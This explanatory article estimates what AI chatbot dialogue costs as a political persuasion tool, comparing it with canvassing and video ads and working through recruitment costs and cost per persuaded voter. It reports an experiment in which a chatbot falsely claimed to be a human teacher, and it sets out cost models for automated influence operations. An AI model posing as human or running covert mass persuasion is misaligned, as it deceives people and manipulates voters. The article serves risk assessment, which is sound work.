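# Cheap one-to-one AI dialogue and the assessment of persuasion risk

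## Why was one-to-one persuasion limited by human labor?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or how they act. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce a static message, which is a text, advertisement or video that stays the same whatever the recipient replies. It can also carry on an AI dialogue, a conversation in which the model argues for a position and answers what the listener says. Campaigners, advertisers and governments used both messages and conversations long before computers could write, but they limited the number of conversations because each one took up a persuader's time.

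The costs of mass messages and personal conversations grow differently with the size of the audience. Producing a leaflet or advertisement is a one-time cost, and each further recipient adds only the cost of delivery. If production costs F and delivery costs d per person, reaching n people costs F + dn, and the production cost per person approaches zero as n rises. For conversations, suppose a canvasser earns w an hour and each completed conversation takes t hours, including time spent walking between doors and knocking on ones that nobody opens. Then n conversations cost wtn, plus training, and the ten-thousandth costs about as much as the tenth. Using volunteers removes the wage, but each conversation still takes as long. J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary from a research network that runs randomized trials, describes what was then Europe's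 largest door-to-door campaign, which needed around 80,000 volunteers to knock on five million doors.

Canvassers spend much of their time on people who never hear the message. In 2001, canvassers in six US cities visited registered voters with a short nonpartisan reminder to vote. Often nobody was home, the address was wrong, or the resident sent them away before they could begin. According to J-PAL's *Getting Out the Vote in Local Elections in the United States*, they reached between 14 and 45 percent of the households on their lists, depending on the city. Voter Gravity's *In The Trenches* (2014), which draws on canvassing records from four of those cities, uses a rate of eight contacts an hour and an assumed hourly wage of $10, so each contact costs $1.25 in pay.

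Changing someone's mind takes longer than reminding them of a date. In *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (2019), Kalla and Broockman tested doorstep conversations in which canvassers traded personal stories with voters and listened without passing judgment. In their first experiment, on attitudes to unauthorized immigrants, local organizations spent about two months preparing. Canvassers then reached 2,374 of the 7,870 people on the researchers' list. About 70 percent of those reached with the full version finished the conversation, which averaged 11 minutes. A shorter version left out the stories, took five minutes and had no detectable effect, which Kalla and Broockman attributed to the missing stories rather than the shorter time. At 11 minutes each, a million conversations would take some 183,000 hours, roughly a year's full-time work for 90 people,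 not counting the time spent walking to doors.

No machine could do a canvasser's job, so campaigns that cut out the human had to use less effective methods. *Cost of Door-to-Door Canvassing Is $19 per Vote, Research Finds*, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, describes research that ranked door-to-door canvassing as the best way to raise turnout and put automated phone calls and mass e-mail at the bottom, as close to useless. Those rankings measure turnout, not changes in people's views, and television advertising shows that a one-way message can persuade.

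### What a language model changes

An AI dialogue doesn't require a human persuader for each conversation, though a ten-minute conversation still takes ten minutes of the listener's attention. The remaining human work comes mostly at the start, as it does with an advertisement. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, based their chatbots' instructions on training materials for human canvassers, then ran four pilot studies and read the transcripts to see whether the chatbots followed the instructions. After that, each conversation cost about five cents of computing.

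Their experiments are typical of the field. Participants on Prolific, an online marketplace for paid survey-takers, typed into a chat box inside a questionnaire. The median conversation had four turns from the participant and five from the chatbot. In the first of the two experiments, the participant typed about 100 words and the chatbot about 260. The model's instructions were to write at an eighth-grade reading level, acknowledge emotions and adapt to what the person said. In one transcript, the participant raised two objections to lower college fees for undocumented immigrants that the writer of a leaflet would have had to anticipate. The first was that lower fees would strain resources meant for residents who had contributed. The chatbot conceded that this was a fair point and replied that many of these students had grown up locally in families that paid local taxes. The participant then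 raised the students' legal status, and the chatbot answered that many of them had no legal route open to them.

In an experiment on the 2024 US presidential race, conversations with AI lasted about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Such conversations are also easy to run in large numbers. Kalla and Broockman needed 230 canvassers to talk with 6,869 voters across three experiments, while a single research project held more than 91,000 AI dialogues with nearly 77,000 people (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Chen, Kalla and colleagues found in 2025 that AI conversations and good advertisements were about equally persuasive, but *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found newer models more persuasive than the ads.

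### Early warnings

Several writers identified the labor constraint, and considered what might happen without it, before anyone had run large experiments on AI persuasion. Barnes's GPT-3-era forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* called existing persuasion "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time." Barnes noted that canvassing seemed to have small effects and that few Americans switched party leanings over several years, and argued that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in a short exchange with a stranger. Barnes was more concerned about prolonged contact. Friends and spouses probably influence people far more than canvassers do because they spend much more time with them, and an AI companion or assistant could spend as much. Barnes gave a 30 percent chance that a persuasive companion would become technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range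 strategic planning, but said the figure was largely made up.

Influence operations, meaning covert or deceptive efforts to sway an audience, had the same bottleneck in a different trade. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, listed the number of propagandists an organization can hire among the limits on its reach. They also worked out when a language model would save money. Suppose a worker earns w an hour and can write L_h posts in that time. Each post then costs w/L_h. If the model drafts posts at a cost of c each, the worker reviews L_r drafts an hour, and a fraction p of the drafts is usable, a usable post costs (c + w/L_r)/p. When c is negligible, the model is cheaper as long as

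L_r/L_h > 1/p.

If one in five machine-written drafts is usable, using them saves labor only when a worker can review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post. At $12 an hour, a worker who writes ten posts an hour costs $1.20 per post. If the same worker instead reviews a hundred drafts an hour, twenty are usable, and the cost falls to 60 cents per post. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, extended this calculation and found that labor was still the main cost of such human-machine teams.

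That arithmetic assumes a person reviews the model's output, which is more practical for posts than for conversations. A reply in a live chat has to arrive within seconds, and a reviewer who approved every turn would spend the whole conversation on one listener, just as a human persuader would. So AI dialogue saves the labor only if the operator trusts the model to answer unsupervised. Goldstein and colleagues named one-on-one chatbots as a tactic that language models might make possible, but they described the models of 2022 as capable of little interactivity or extended dialogue.

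Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, compared AI persuasion with campaigning by people. Door-knocking was expensive and needed volunteers, and a company that hired a celebrity could not film a separate advertisement for every customer. A chatbot with a personal connection to its user could tailor its message to that person, and Burtell and Woodside warned that such systems might remove nearly all humans from the persuasion process and shift mass opinion quickly. They pointed to Xiaoice, a companion chatbot whose sessions averaged 23 conversational turns by its developers' count, compared with nine in text conversations between people. The long sessions show that people will spend time talking to a chatbot, but not that doing so changes their opinions.

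### How researchers measure a persuasion effect

To find out whether persuasion changed people's opinions, researchers randomly assign them to a persuasion or control condition, then ask both groups the same questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in everything except the condition. The persuasion effect is the average difference in their answers. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, the control group watched a video on an unrelated subject.

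People who open the door to a canvasser differ from people who do not, so comparing those who talked with everyone else would mix the conversation's effect with those differences. Kalla and Broockman therefore sent canvassers to the control group as well, for a one-minute chat about something other than immigration. This let them compare two groups of people who had all opened the door.

Effects on support for a policy are measured in percentage points (pp). If 40 percent of the control group and 45 percent of the group that had a persuasive conversation support a policy, the effect is 5 pp. About 40 in every 100 people in the second group would have supported the policy without the conversation, so the conversations produced a net gain of five supporters per 100 people. The net gain would also be five if eight people started supporting the policy and three stopped. Researchers can't tell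 from the experiment which people changed their minds.

A percentage-point effect also depends on how researchers define a supporter. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale, counted any degree of agreement as support, and grouped indifference with opposition. Their measure therefore captures a move from indifference to mild agreement but not a move from strong to mild opposition. By this measure, the chatbot raised support for in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately after the conversation.

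Other results are also reported in points but measure different things. The presidential-race experiment that Bailey and Torres describe moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a rating scale, which could happen without anyone changing their vote. People's Action (2020), a campaigning organization, reported that long telephone conversations raised Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump by 3.1 points. A voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so about 1.6 switchers per 100 completed calls would produce that increase.

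### Exposure and acceptance

Researchers arrange and pay for every participant in a survey experiment to get the message, but in ordinary life most people miss most political messages. Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, made this part of a theory of public opinion called the receive-accept-sample model. In this model, a person first receives or misses a message, then accepts or rejects it if they received it. "Sample" means that when a pollster calls, people put together an answer on the spot from whatever ideas are uppermost in their minds. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, traced the two-step account of attitude change to older research. He defended the model's core but granted that it explains the positions people state in surveys better than some other opinions that matter in politics.

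Persuasion campaigns involve two steps: exposure, when a person receives the message or enters the conversation, and acceptance, when an exposed person changes their view. The effect on the whole target population is the share exposed multiplied by the average effect among them. The six-city canvassing drives illustrate this, although the outcome was turnout rather than attitudes. Voting rose by 7.1 percentage points among people whom canvassers could reach and by 2.1 points across everyone on their lists, which is what one would expect if they reached about three in ten.

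The two steps can also work against each other. In Zaller's model, people who follow politics closely receive more messages but also know enough to notice and resist those that conflict with their existing leanings. People who would be easier to persuade are often not listening. An effect measured among people who turned up may therefore be a poor guide to the effect on those who stayed away.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues applied the two steps to AI dialogue, arguing that earlier chatbot studies had measured acceptance but not the cost of getting people into the conversation. A chatbot can only hold a conversation with someone who types, whereas an advertisement before a video can play to someone who would rather skip it.

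## What does one AI conversation cost?

Anyone who runs an AI dialogue pays for the computing that generates the model's replies (the inference cost), for delivering messages, and for recruiting a person to take part. Delivery costs almost nothing on a web page, but texting services charge for messages. Recruitment may mean buying advertisements, paying participants, or texting a long list of people who mostly don't answer.

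Let g be the inference cost of a conversation, n the number of exchanges, m the price of delivering one exchange, i the price of inviting one person, and a the opt-in rate, meaning the share of people invited who take part. The cost per conversation is then

g + nm + i/a.

If an invitation costs 5 cents and one person in a hundred accepts, each conversation costs $5 in invitations, before the cost of generating any text. The formula leaves out the fixed cost of setting up the system. At Convos, a company that sells AI texting to political campaigns, clients supply candidate biographies, policies and event details, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*.

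### Generating the replies

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a piece of a word. A hundred tokens make about 75 English words. Input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, have separate prices, and output usually costs several times more. The model doesn't retain a conversation between replies, so the software resends the instructions and the whole conversation so far for each reply. The operator therefore pays for the listener's opening message again every time the model replies.

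Suppose the instructions take S tokens, each message from the listener u tokens and each reply r tokens. At turn k the model reads the instructions, k messages from the listener and k − 1 of its own earlier replies, which makes S + ku + (k − 1)r tokens. Adding this up over n turns gives

input = n(S + u) + (u + r)n(n − 1)/2

output = nr.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic figures for a long conversation. Its persuasive conversations had medians of six turns and 14 minutes, and the AI's replies averaged 294 words, or about 392 tokens. Participants in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues typed about 22 words (30 tokens) per turn. With messages of these lengths and 1,000 tokens of instructions, a six-turn conversation uses 12,510 input tokens and 2,352 output tokens.

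Each dollar on the price of a million input tokens therefore adds about 1.25 cents to the cost of the conversation, and each dollar on the price of a million output tokens adds about a quarter of a cent. Prices differ widely between models and change often, so the table below uses two sets of assumed prices to show the range. The higher set, for a leading commercial model, is $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The lower set, for a cheap open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers), is $0.50 and $2.

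| Conversation | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost at higher prices | Cost at lower prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six turns | 12,510 | 2,352 | 12.1 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Six turns, repeated input at a tenth of the price | 12,510 | 2,352 | 7.9 cents | 0.7 cents |
| Six turns, 500 hidden tokens before each reply | 12,510 | 5,352 | 19.6 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Twelve turns | 40,212 | 4,704 | 31.9 cents | 3.0 cents |
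| Fifty turns | 568,450 | 19,600 | $3.33 | 32 cents |

The second row allows for caching, in which the provider stores its processing of text the model has already read and charges less to reuse it. About three-quarters of the input in the six-turn conversation is repeated text. Hidden reasoning raises the cost. Many models write out a plan before they answer, and the operator pays for it as output although the listener never sees it. Chen and colleagues instructed their chatbot to pick out the relevant guidelines and work out how to steer the participant toward the policy before each reply. They limited the replies to 60 words, so the hidden text could easily have been longer than the visible text.

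The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length, because the model processes the whole history again at every turn. Doubling the number of turns from six to twelve more than triples the input. This matters for the few people who have long conversations. Marty Santalucia, whose firm Vector Political sells AI texting to campaigns, said in an interview for NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that some people talk to the firm's software for hours. At the higher prices, a fifty-turn conversation costs more than $3 without caching and about 87 cents with it.

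Chen and colleagues reported a cost of five cents per conversation in 2025. That is between the table's two prices for six turns, but their conversations were far shorter. In their second experiment, the chatbot wrote a median of 281 words per conversation, fewer than in the average single reply in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The chatbot's instructions probably explain much of the cost. In the first experiment, they were about a thousand words long and included ready-made answers to three common objections. The chatbot's opening line was scripted, so the median conversation needed four generated replies. Sending the instructions four times took more than 5,000 tokens, while the visible text came to fewer than 400. An operator could save money by shortening or caching the instructions, but the savings would be small at five cents per conversation.

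### The million-dollar estimate

In MIT Technology Review in December 2025, Feldman and Pappu estimated that generating AI conversations for an entire electorate would cost less than $1 million. They allowed 2,700 tokens for each of 174 million voters, or about 470 billion tokens in total. Their estimate implies a price of at most $2.13 per million tokens, or just over half a cent per voter.

Feldman and Pappu's implied price falls between the two sets in the table, but 2,700 tokens cover only a short conversation. With instructions of 1,000 tokens, sent in full each time, and replies of 56 words, two exchanges use about 2,300 tokens and three use about 3,600. Giving every voter the six-turn conversation instead would cost $5.5 million at their implied price and $21 million at the higher prices in the table. A presidential campaign could afford either, so as an estimate of computing costs,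 theirs holds up reasonably well even when each conversation uses more tokens.

The computing bill doesn't cover the other two terms in the formula. It is what the campaign would pay if every voter in the country started a conversation unprompted. Texting 174 million people costs money whether or not they answer, and most won't. A chatbot on a web page avoids the texting charge, but someone still has to bring people to the page.

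A campaign would spend even less if it talked only to the voters who decide a close election, but it can't identify them beforehand. Computing for 80,000 six-turn conversations costs less than $10,000 even at the higher prices. Suppose 80,000 of a state's 8 million voters would change their vote after a conversation, and nothing in the campaign's records distinguishes them from the rest. The campaign would then have to approach, on average, a hundred people for each one whose vote would change. Better data would narrow the search, but a campaign can't know which votes will be decisive until it knows how everyone else has voted.

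### Paying a person instead

Hackenburg and colleagues also paid human persuaders to do the same job by text, which gives a direct comparison. Professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm received £140 an hour, or about £33 for a 14-minute conversation. Members of the public recruited online received £12 an hour, or £2.80 per conversation. Competitive debaters received £30 an hour, or £7 per conversation, plus bonuses averaging about £8.50 per conversation.

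The canvassers' rate was needed to recruit experienced professionals for a study, and a campaign would normally pay much less, so the £12 rate is the fairer test of whether AI is cheap. Even if a pound were worth only a dollar, £2.80 would be more than 20 times the cost of the six-turn conversation at the table's higher prices, and more than 250 times its cost at the lower ones.

These comparisons treat the length of the conversation as fixed, but a person can't write as much as a model in 14 minutes. Before coaching, the debaters averaged 54 words per reply and spent about 95 seconds on each. At that speed, a person would need about 52 minutes to write six replies of 294 words each, which would cost £10 at the lower wage or £121 at the canvassers' rate. A model's entire output for the six-turn conversation costs about 6 cents at the higher prices.

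The listener's time costs the same whether a person or a model does the persuading. If a researcher buys 14 minutes of it at £12 an hour, that adds another £2.80. Replacing a £12-an-hour persuader with a model then cuts the total by about half, from £5.60 to a little over £2.80, nearly all of which pays for the listener's time. Replacing a £140-an-hour canvasser cuts the total from about £35 to the same £2.80 or so.

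### Getting someone to reply

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided, in support of the liberal candidate Chris Taylor. One message asked whether the recipient had questions about Taylor's record, introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and invited a reply. The group said that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

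Convos, which sells the product, reports in its case study of the race that texting 1,172,587 people led to 21,316 conversations. The program cost about $84,000, or 7 cents for each person texted, which is about the same as generating a whole six-turn conversation with caching at the higher prices. But the campaign had to text 55 people for each conversation according to Convos's count, or up to 117 for each person who responded according to the client's, so each conversation cost roughly $4 or $8, depending on which count is right.

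Both counts may be right. "Over 10,000" is a minimum, and one person may have held more than one conversation, or the two organizations may have counted at different times. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports more than 10,000 conversations, rather than people, in less than three weeks. Someone who texts back a single question has responded, but has not had a conversation comparable to the 14-minute exchanges in the experiments. When Chen and colleagues recruited paid participants through advertisements, they counted 102 conversations if they required one message from the participant, and 73 if they required two.

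Santalucia told NPR that 10 to 20 percent of the people who respond to Vector Political's texts exchange ten or more messages. If the same share did so in Wisconsin, each of those longer conversations would have cost about $20 to $84. This is a rough guess because it applies one vendor's figure to another's campaign, but it suggests that $4 understates the price of a conversation in which the model has time to answer objections.

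In another respect, the calculation overstates the cost of a conversation, because it assigns the whole $84,000 to the conversations even though everyone else on the list also received a static message supporting Taylor. If the texts persuaded some people who never replied, part of the money paid for that. Neither count measures persuasion, and Taylor's large margin of victory can't show whether the conversations changed any votes.

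It is also unclear how closely the Wisconsin assistant resembled the chatbots in the experiments. Tom Carroll, a co-founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that the assistant differed from chatbots such as ChatGPT and relied only on material from Defend Our Courts. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, published in October 2026, describes the campaign texting agents now in use as large language models given approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. Restricting an assistant to approved material shouldn't change the cost much, because adding source documents lengthens the input, and input is cheap.

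Some human work remains. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the recipient engages. Campaigns & Elections describes Convos's software as sending the opening texts itself. Either way, the campaign pays for the first text before it knows whether anyone will answer. Answers are getting harder to obtain because many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts, and Apple and other companies have introduced filters that can move them out of the main inbox. The campaign may still pay for a filtered text, even though it is less likely to start a conversation.

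The pace of the Wisconsin campaign suggests that it was limited by how many people would talk to the AI, not by computing capacity. Over three weeks, it averaged about 500 or 1,000 conversations a day, depending on the count, while CBS News reports that such systems can hold thousands a day. Vector Political's figures suggest the same limit. It reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about one for every 80 to 125 texts sent.

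The Wisconsin figures also give context for the million-dollar estimate. Texting all 174 million voters once, at 7 cents each, would cost about $12.5 million. If they replied at the Wisconsin rates, the campaign would get between 1.5 million and 3.2 million conversations. More than 98 percent of the electorate would never have one, and spending more on computing wouldn't change that.

In the recruitment trials by Chen and colleagues, a conversation cost between $2.39 and $3.68, of which five cents was for inference and the rest was for advertising or participants' pay. They used these totals to estimate the cost of persuading one voter, and Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, gives the published range as $48 to $75.

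Getting people's attention now accounts for most of the cost. Even at the table's higher prices, making the computing free would take only about 12 cents off a $4 conversation, while doubling the opt-in rate would take off nearly $2. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, including about politics, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. A company that runs one of these chatbots could argue for a position in those conversations without sending any invitations, so its extra cost would be close to the inference cost alone.

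## What does it cost to change one mind?

A $4 conversation is cheap if it wins over one listener in ten and expensive if it wins over one in a thousand. The cost per persuaded person takes account of both the price and the effect:

cost per persuaded person = cost per contact / persuasion effect.

The cost per persuaded person is the cost of a conversation divided by the persuasion effect, with the effect written as a fraction (5 percentage points is 0.05). At $4 a conversation, that is $40 per person for an effect of 10 percentage points and $4,000 for an effect of 0.1. Because the effect is a net change, this is the cost of one additional supporter.

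Chen and colleagues made the most complete published estimate of the cost per person persuaded by AI dialogue. They divided the price of a conversation, measured in three recruitment trials, by the persuasion effect, measured in two survey experiments. The result was $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for a chatbot, against $100 for video advertising. According to Hedrih, the upper chatbot figure is $75 in the version published in the Journal of Experimental Political Science. The chatbot is cheaper in this estimate only because of an assumption about how little advertisements achieve outside a survey.

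### Chatbots against campaign videos

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,150 people to four groups. One group discussed in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants with a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI, and another discussed it with a chatbot that claimed to be a human teacher. Both chatbots ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The third group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher described undocumented students who did well at school but couldn't afford college. Chen and colleagues chose this video because it had a large effect in earlier research. The fourth group was the control.

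Participants then answered three questions about immigrants' access to college funding, each on a five-point scale. On the average of the three, the chatbots moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who answered again, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points. Such small differences between the chatbots and the video could easily arise by chance. The chatbots were about equally persuasive whether they identified themselves as AI or as human.

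Chen and colleagues based their cost estimates on the share of people who supported the tuition policy. They put the effect at about 13 pp immediately and 5 pp after five weeks, but their detailed results for the chatbot on that question are 15.5 and 6.9 pp. The lower figures are closer to the chatbot's averages across all three questions, 12.4 and 5.3 pp. Using 6.9 pp instead of 5 would cut the chatbot's cost per persuaded person by a little over a quarter. The video's cost would fall by a similar proportion, since its effect after five weeks was 7.0 pp, so the choice hardly affects the comparison. Sampling error creates more uncertainty. The 95 percent confidence interval around 6.9 pp runs from about 4 to 10 pp, which by itself could put a $74 estimate anywhere between about $37 and $98.

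Campaigns rarely run three-minute advertisements, so in March 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with videos of 30 to 60 seconds. They recruited 5,267 people, switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and added two issues. On one of these, the minimum wage, both the chatbot and the advertisement argued the conservative side.

| Position argued for | Chatbot | Advertisement |
|---|---|---|
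| In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 pp | 19.1 pp |
| No increase in the federal minimum wage to $15 | 12.5 pp | 9.7 pp |
| Transgender people's use of the restroom matching their gender | 6.0 pp | 9.8 pp |

Across the three issues, the two methods differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. On the full five-point scale, the advertisements did better by 0.06 points. Chen and colleagues measured only immediate effects in this experiment, so the five-week figure in their cost estimates comes from the first experiment alone.

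The chatbots did better in a follow-up that three of the same researchers ran in August 2025. Chen and colleagues tested four newer models on the tuition question and found an average effect of 20.3 pp, against 13.5 pp for a short video. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 pp. A technical fault had left the advertisement blank, so the researchers used its effect from the March experiment, adjusted for differences between the two samples, which lowered it from 9.7 to 5.9 pp.

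However, the chatbots' scores had barely risen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already reached 20.3 pp on tuition and 12.5 pp on the minimum wage in March, and most of the new gap comes from lower figures for the advertisements. Comparisons between experiments run months apart on different samples are rough. The random assignment in August supports the chatbots' lead on tuition, but it is weaker evidence that models had become more persuasive since March.

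### From a conversation to a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues calculated the cost of changing one mind by dividing the price of a conversation by 0.05. They assumed that each conversation in their recruitment trials would have the five-week effect found in the survey experiment, 5 percentage points. They did not estimate how far people in the trials changed their views.

In the first trial, in February 2025, advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot cost $199.74. They reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed at least one message. Advertising therefore cost $3.63 per conversation, and inference added five cents, for a total of $3.68. At a rate of 0.05 persuaded voters per conversation, the cost is about $74 per persuaded voter.

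In the second trial, Chen and colleagues offered people $1 for taking part. They spent $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on gift cards, and 102 people typed at least one message. Including inference, each conversation cost $2.64, or $53 per persuaded voter. Many people came only for the gift card: in 59 percent of the conversations, the user typed nothing and saw only an opening line with no argument. Counting only the 73 conversations with at least two user messages raises the cost to $3.67 per conversation and $73 per persuaded voter. By that stricter count, paying people saved almost nothing compared with the first trial, although Chen and colleagues used the looser count for the first trial.

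On Prolific, a conversation cost $2.39 including the participant's pay, the platform's fee and inference. That works out at $48 per persuaded voter.

The advertising estimate has one more step, because Chen and colleagues doubted that a video would work as well in ordinary life as in a survey, where participants had to watch it and were told to pay close attention. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of the survey effect would remain if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube ad. Their answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, which reduced the 5 pp effect to 0.05 pp. Practitioners told them that 1,000 showings cost about $50 during the 2024 campaign, or 5 cents each. Dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100 for each mind changed.

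### How much of the survey effect carries over?

The transfer rate is the share of a survey effect that carries over to ordinary life. Chen and colleagues used a rate of 1 percent for advertisements and 100 percent for chatbots. They acknowledged both choices and noted that the people they recruited through Meta seemed less persuadable, or less willing to engage, than those on Prolific.

Call the transfer rate d for advertisements and e for dialogue. If both methods have the same survey effect E, and cost c_a and c_d per contact, dialogue is cheaper when

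c_d/(eE) < c_a/(dE), or equivalently d/e < c_a/c_d.

The survey effect cancels out, leaving c_a/c_d, the cost of showing one advertisement divided by the cost of one conversation. If an advertisement costs 5 cents to show, this ratio is 1.4 percent for conversations recruited through unpaid Meta advertisements, 1.9 percent for the paid version and 2.1 percent for Prolific. In the first case a conversation costs $3.68, enough to show the advertisement to about 74 people, so it has to change as many minds as those 74 showings to be equally cost-effective.

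The next table applies different transfer rates to the prices reported by Chen and colleagues, keeping the survey effect at 5 percentage points. They compare the advertising figure in the bottom row with the dialogue figures in the top row.

| Transfer rate | Video advertisement | Unpaid Meta | Paid Meta | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 | $53 | $48 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $123 | $88 | $80 |
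| 14% | $7 | $526 | $377 | $341 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 | $5,280 | $4,780 |

If advertisements keep 14 percent of their survey effect in ordinary life, the experts' median estimate, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same rate to the chatbot raises the Meta estimate to $526. That rate is probably too low for the chatbot, since the experts were judging an advertisement. Someone who sees an advertisement before a video may look away, whereas someone who has typed several replies has at least been reading. But even if dialogue kept its full survey effect, it would cost more per persuaded voter under all three recruitment methods once advertisements kept more than 2.1 percent of theirs. To match advertisements that keep 14 percent, conversations would have to be roughly seven to ten times as persuasive in ordinary life as they were in the survey.

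The condition is easier to meet if chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements, because c_a/c_d is then multiplied by the ratio of the chatbot's survey effect to the advertisement's. In the August 2025 results on tuition, those effects were 20.3 and 13.5 pp, which raises the break-even range from 1.4–2.1 percent to 2.0–3.1 percent. The adjusted minimum-wage figures raise it to 3.1–4.8 percent. All of these ranges are well below 14 percent, but if two or three of the 12 experts chose very low numbers, that would show that informed people disagree about whether advertisements fall above or below the break-even point.

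At least one expert did answer 1 percent, and Chen and colleagues had reasons to choose that answer. Field experiments often find that campaigns persuade hardly anyone, and experts tend to overestimate how well messages work. The low rate also makes sense in a risk assessment because it favors the chatbot, and even then the chatbot cost at least about half as much as advertising. The calculation therefore supports the claim that chatbots were cheaper less well than it supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that chatbots in 2025 posed no substantially greater threat than existing methods.

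The experts were asked about the effect one day after someone saw the advertisement, starting from an immediate effect of 16 pp, but Chen and colleagues applied the experts' answers to the effect after five weeks. The advertisement's first day of fading may therefore be counted twice. Applied to the immediate effect, a 1 percent transfer rate leaves 0.16 pp, or $31 per person persuaded a day later, and a 14 percent rate leaves 2.24 pp, or about $2.

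### The price of attention

Google put the price of unskippable YouTube advertisements at $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings, far below the practitioners' $50. At those prices, even with a transfer rate of 1 percent, advertising costs $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, less than any of the chatbot estimates.

Chen and colleagues point out that advertising prices rise before a major election, which may explain part of the gap. They ran their Meta trials in February and March 2025, when no national election was near, so they compared election-season prices for video with off-season prices for recruitment. If Meta's prices doubled during a campaign, the unpaid conversations would cost $7.31 each, or $146 per persuaded voter.

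Recruitment prices also vary with the audience and the request. In the first Meta trial, a click cost about 31 cents. In *Follow Nudges without Budges* (2025), which used social media advertisements to ask people to follow reliable health sources, a click cost between $2.17 and $4.19. If clicks on the chatbot advertisement had cost that much, and the same one in twelve had led to a conversation, the cost per persuaded voter would have been roughly $510 to $990. This range is not a forecast, because the health campaign had a different purpose and a narrower audience, but it is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from 55 conversations.

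Conversations in the texting campaign before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election cost roughly $4 or $8 each, depending on whose count is right. If they had the full 5-percentage-point effect, which comes from a survey on a different subject, the cost would be about $80 to $170 per persuaded voter. The longer conversations cost an estimated $20 to $84 each, which would come to between $400 and $1,680 per persuaded voter.

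When recruitment takes up most of the budget, it pays to use the most persuasive model available. In another experiment in November 2025, Chen and colleagues found average effects ranging from 11.8 pp for xAI's Grok 4 to 18.7 pp for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the more persuasive model cost 12 cents per conversation instead of five, the price of a $3.68 conversation would rise by about 2 percent, but the larger effect would cut the cost per persuaded person by more than a third.

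A company whose chatbot people already use does not have to pay for recruitment, so a five-cent conversation with a 5 pp effect costs it $1 per persuaded person. Five cents is also the practitioners' price for one showing of a video advertisement, so dialogue would be cheaper per persuaded person whenever it kept a larger share of its survey effect than the advertisement did.

### What counts as a persuaded voter

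In Chen and colleagues' study, a "persuaded voter" is a net gain of one person who agrees, at least mildly, that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition. They sometimes call their result a cost per vote, but they didn't observe any votes. The person gained may care little about the issue, may already have preferred the candidate who shares the new view, or may not vote.

Effects on candidate choice can be much smaller. People's Action reported that its long telephone conversations produced about 1.6 switchers per 100 completed calls. If AI conversations with people recruited through Meta had the same effect, each switcher would cost about $237 instead of $74. Human volunteers made those calls, and the organization was reporting on its own program, so the figure only illustrates how much the cost depends on the outcome measured. *Artificial intelligence can persuade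 people to take political actions* (2026) reports no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on behavior across the models and strategies it covers, so a campaign cannot assume that whatever shifts opinions most will also change behavior most.

### What conventional campaigns pay

Field experiments on candidate choice give little reason to think that ordinary campaign contact changes minds cheaply. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review, *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, covered 49 field experiments and estimated an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. If the true effect is zero, the cost per persuaded voter has no upper limit. The exceptions included contact long before election day, whose effects faded, and campaigns that put unusual effort into finding persuadable voters.

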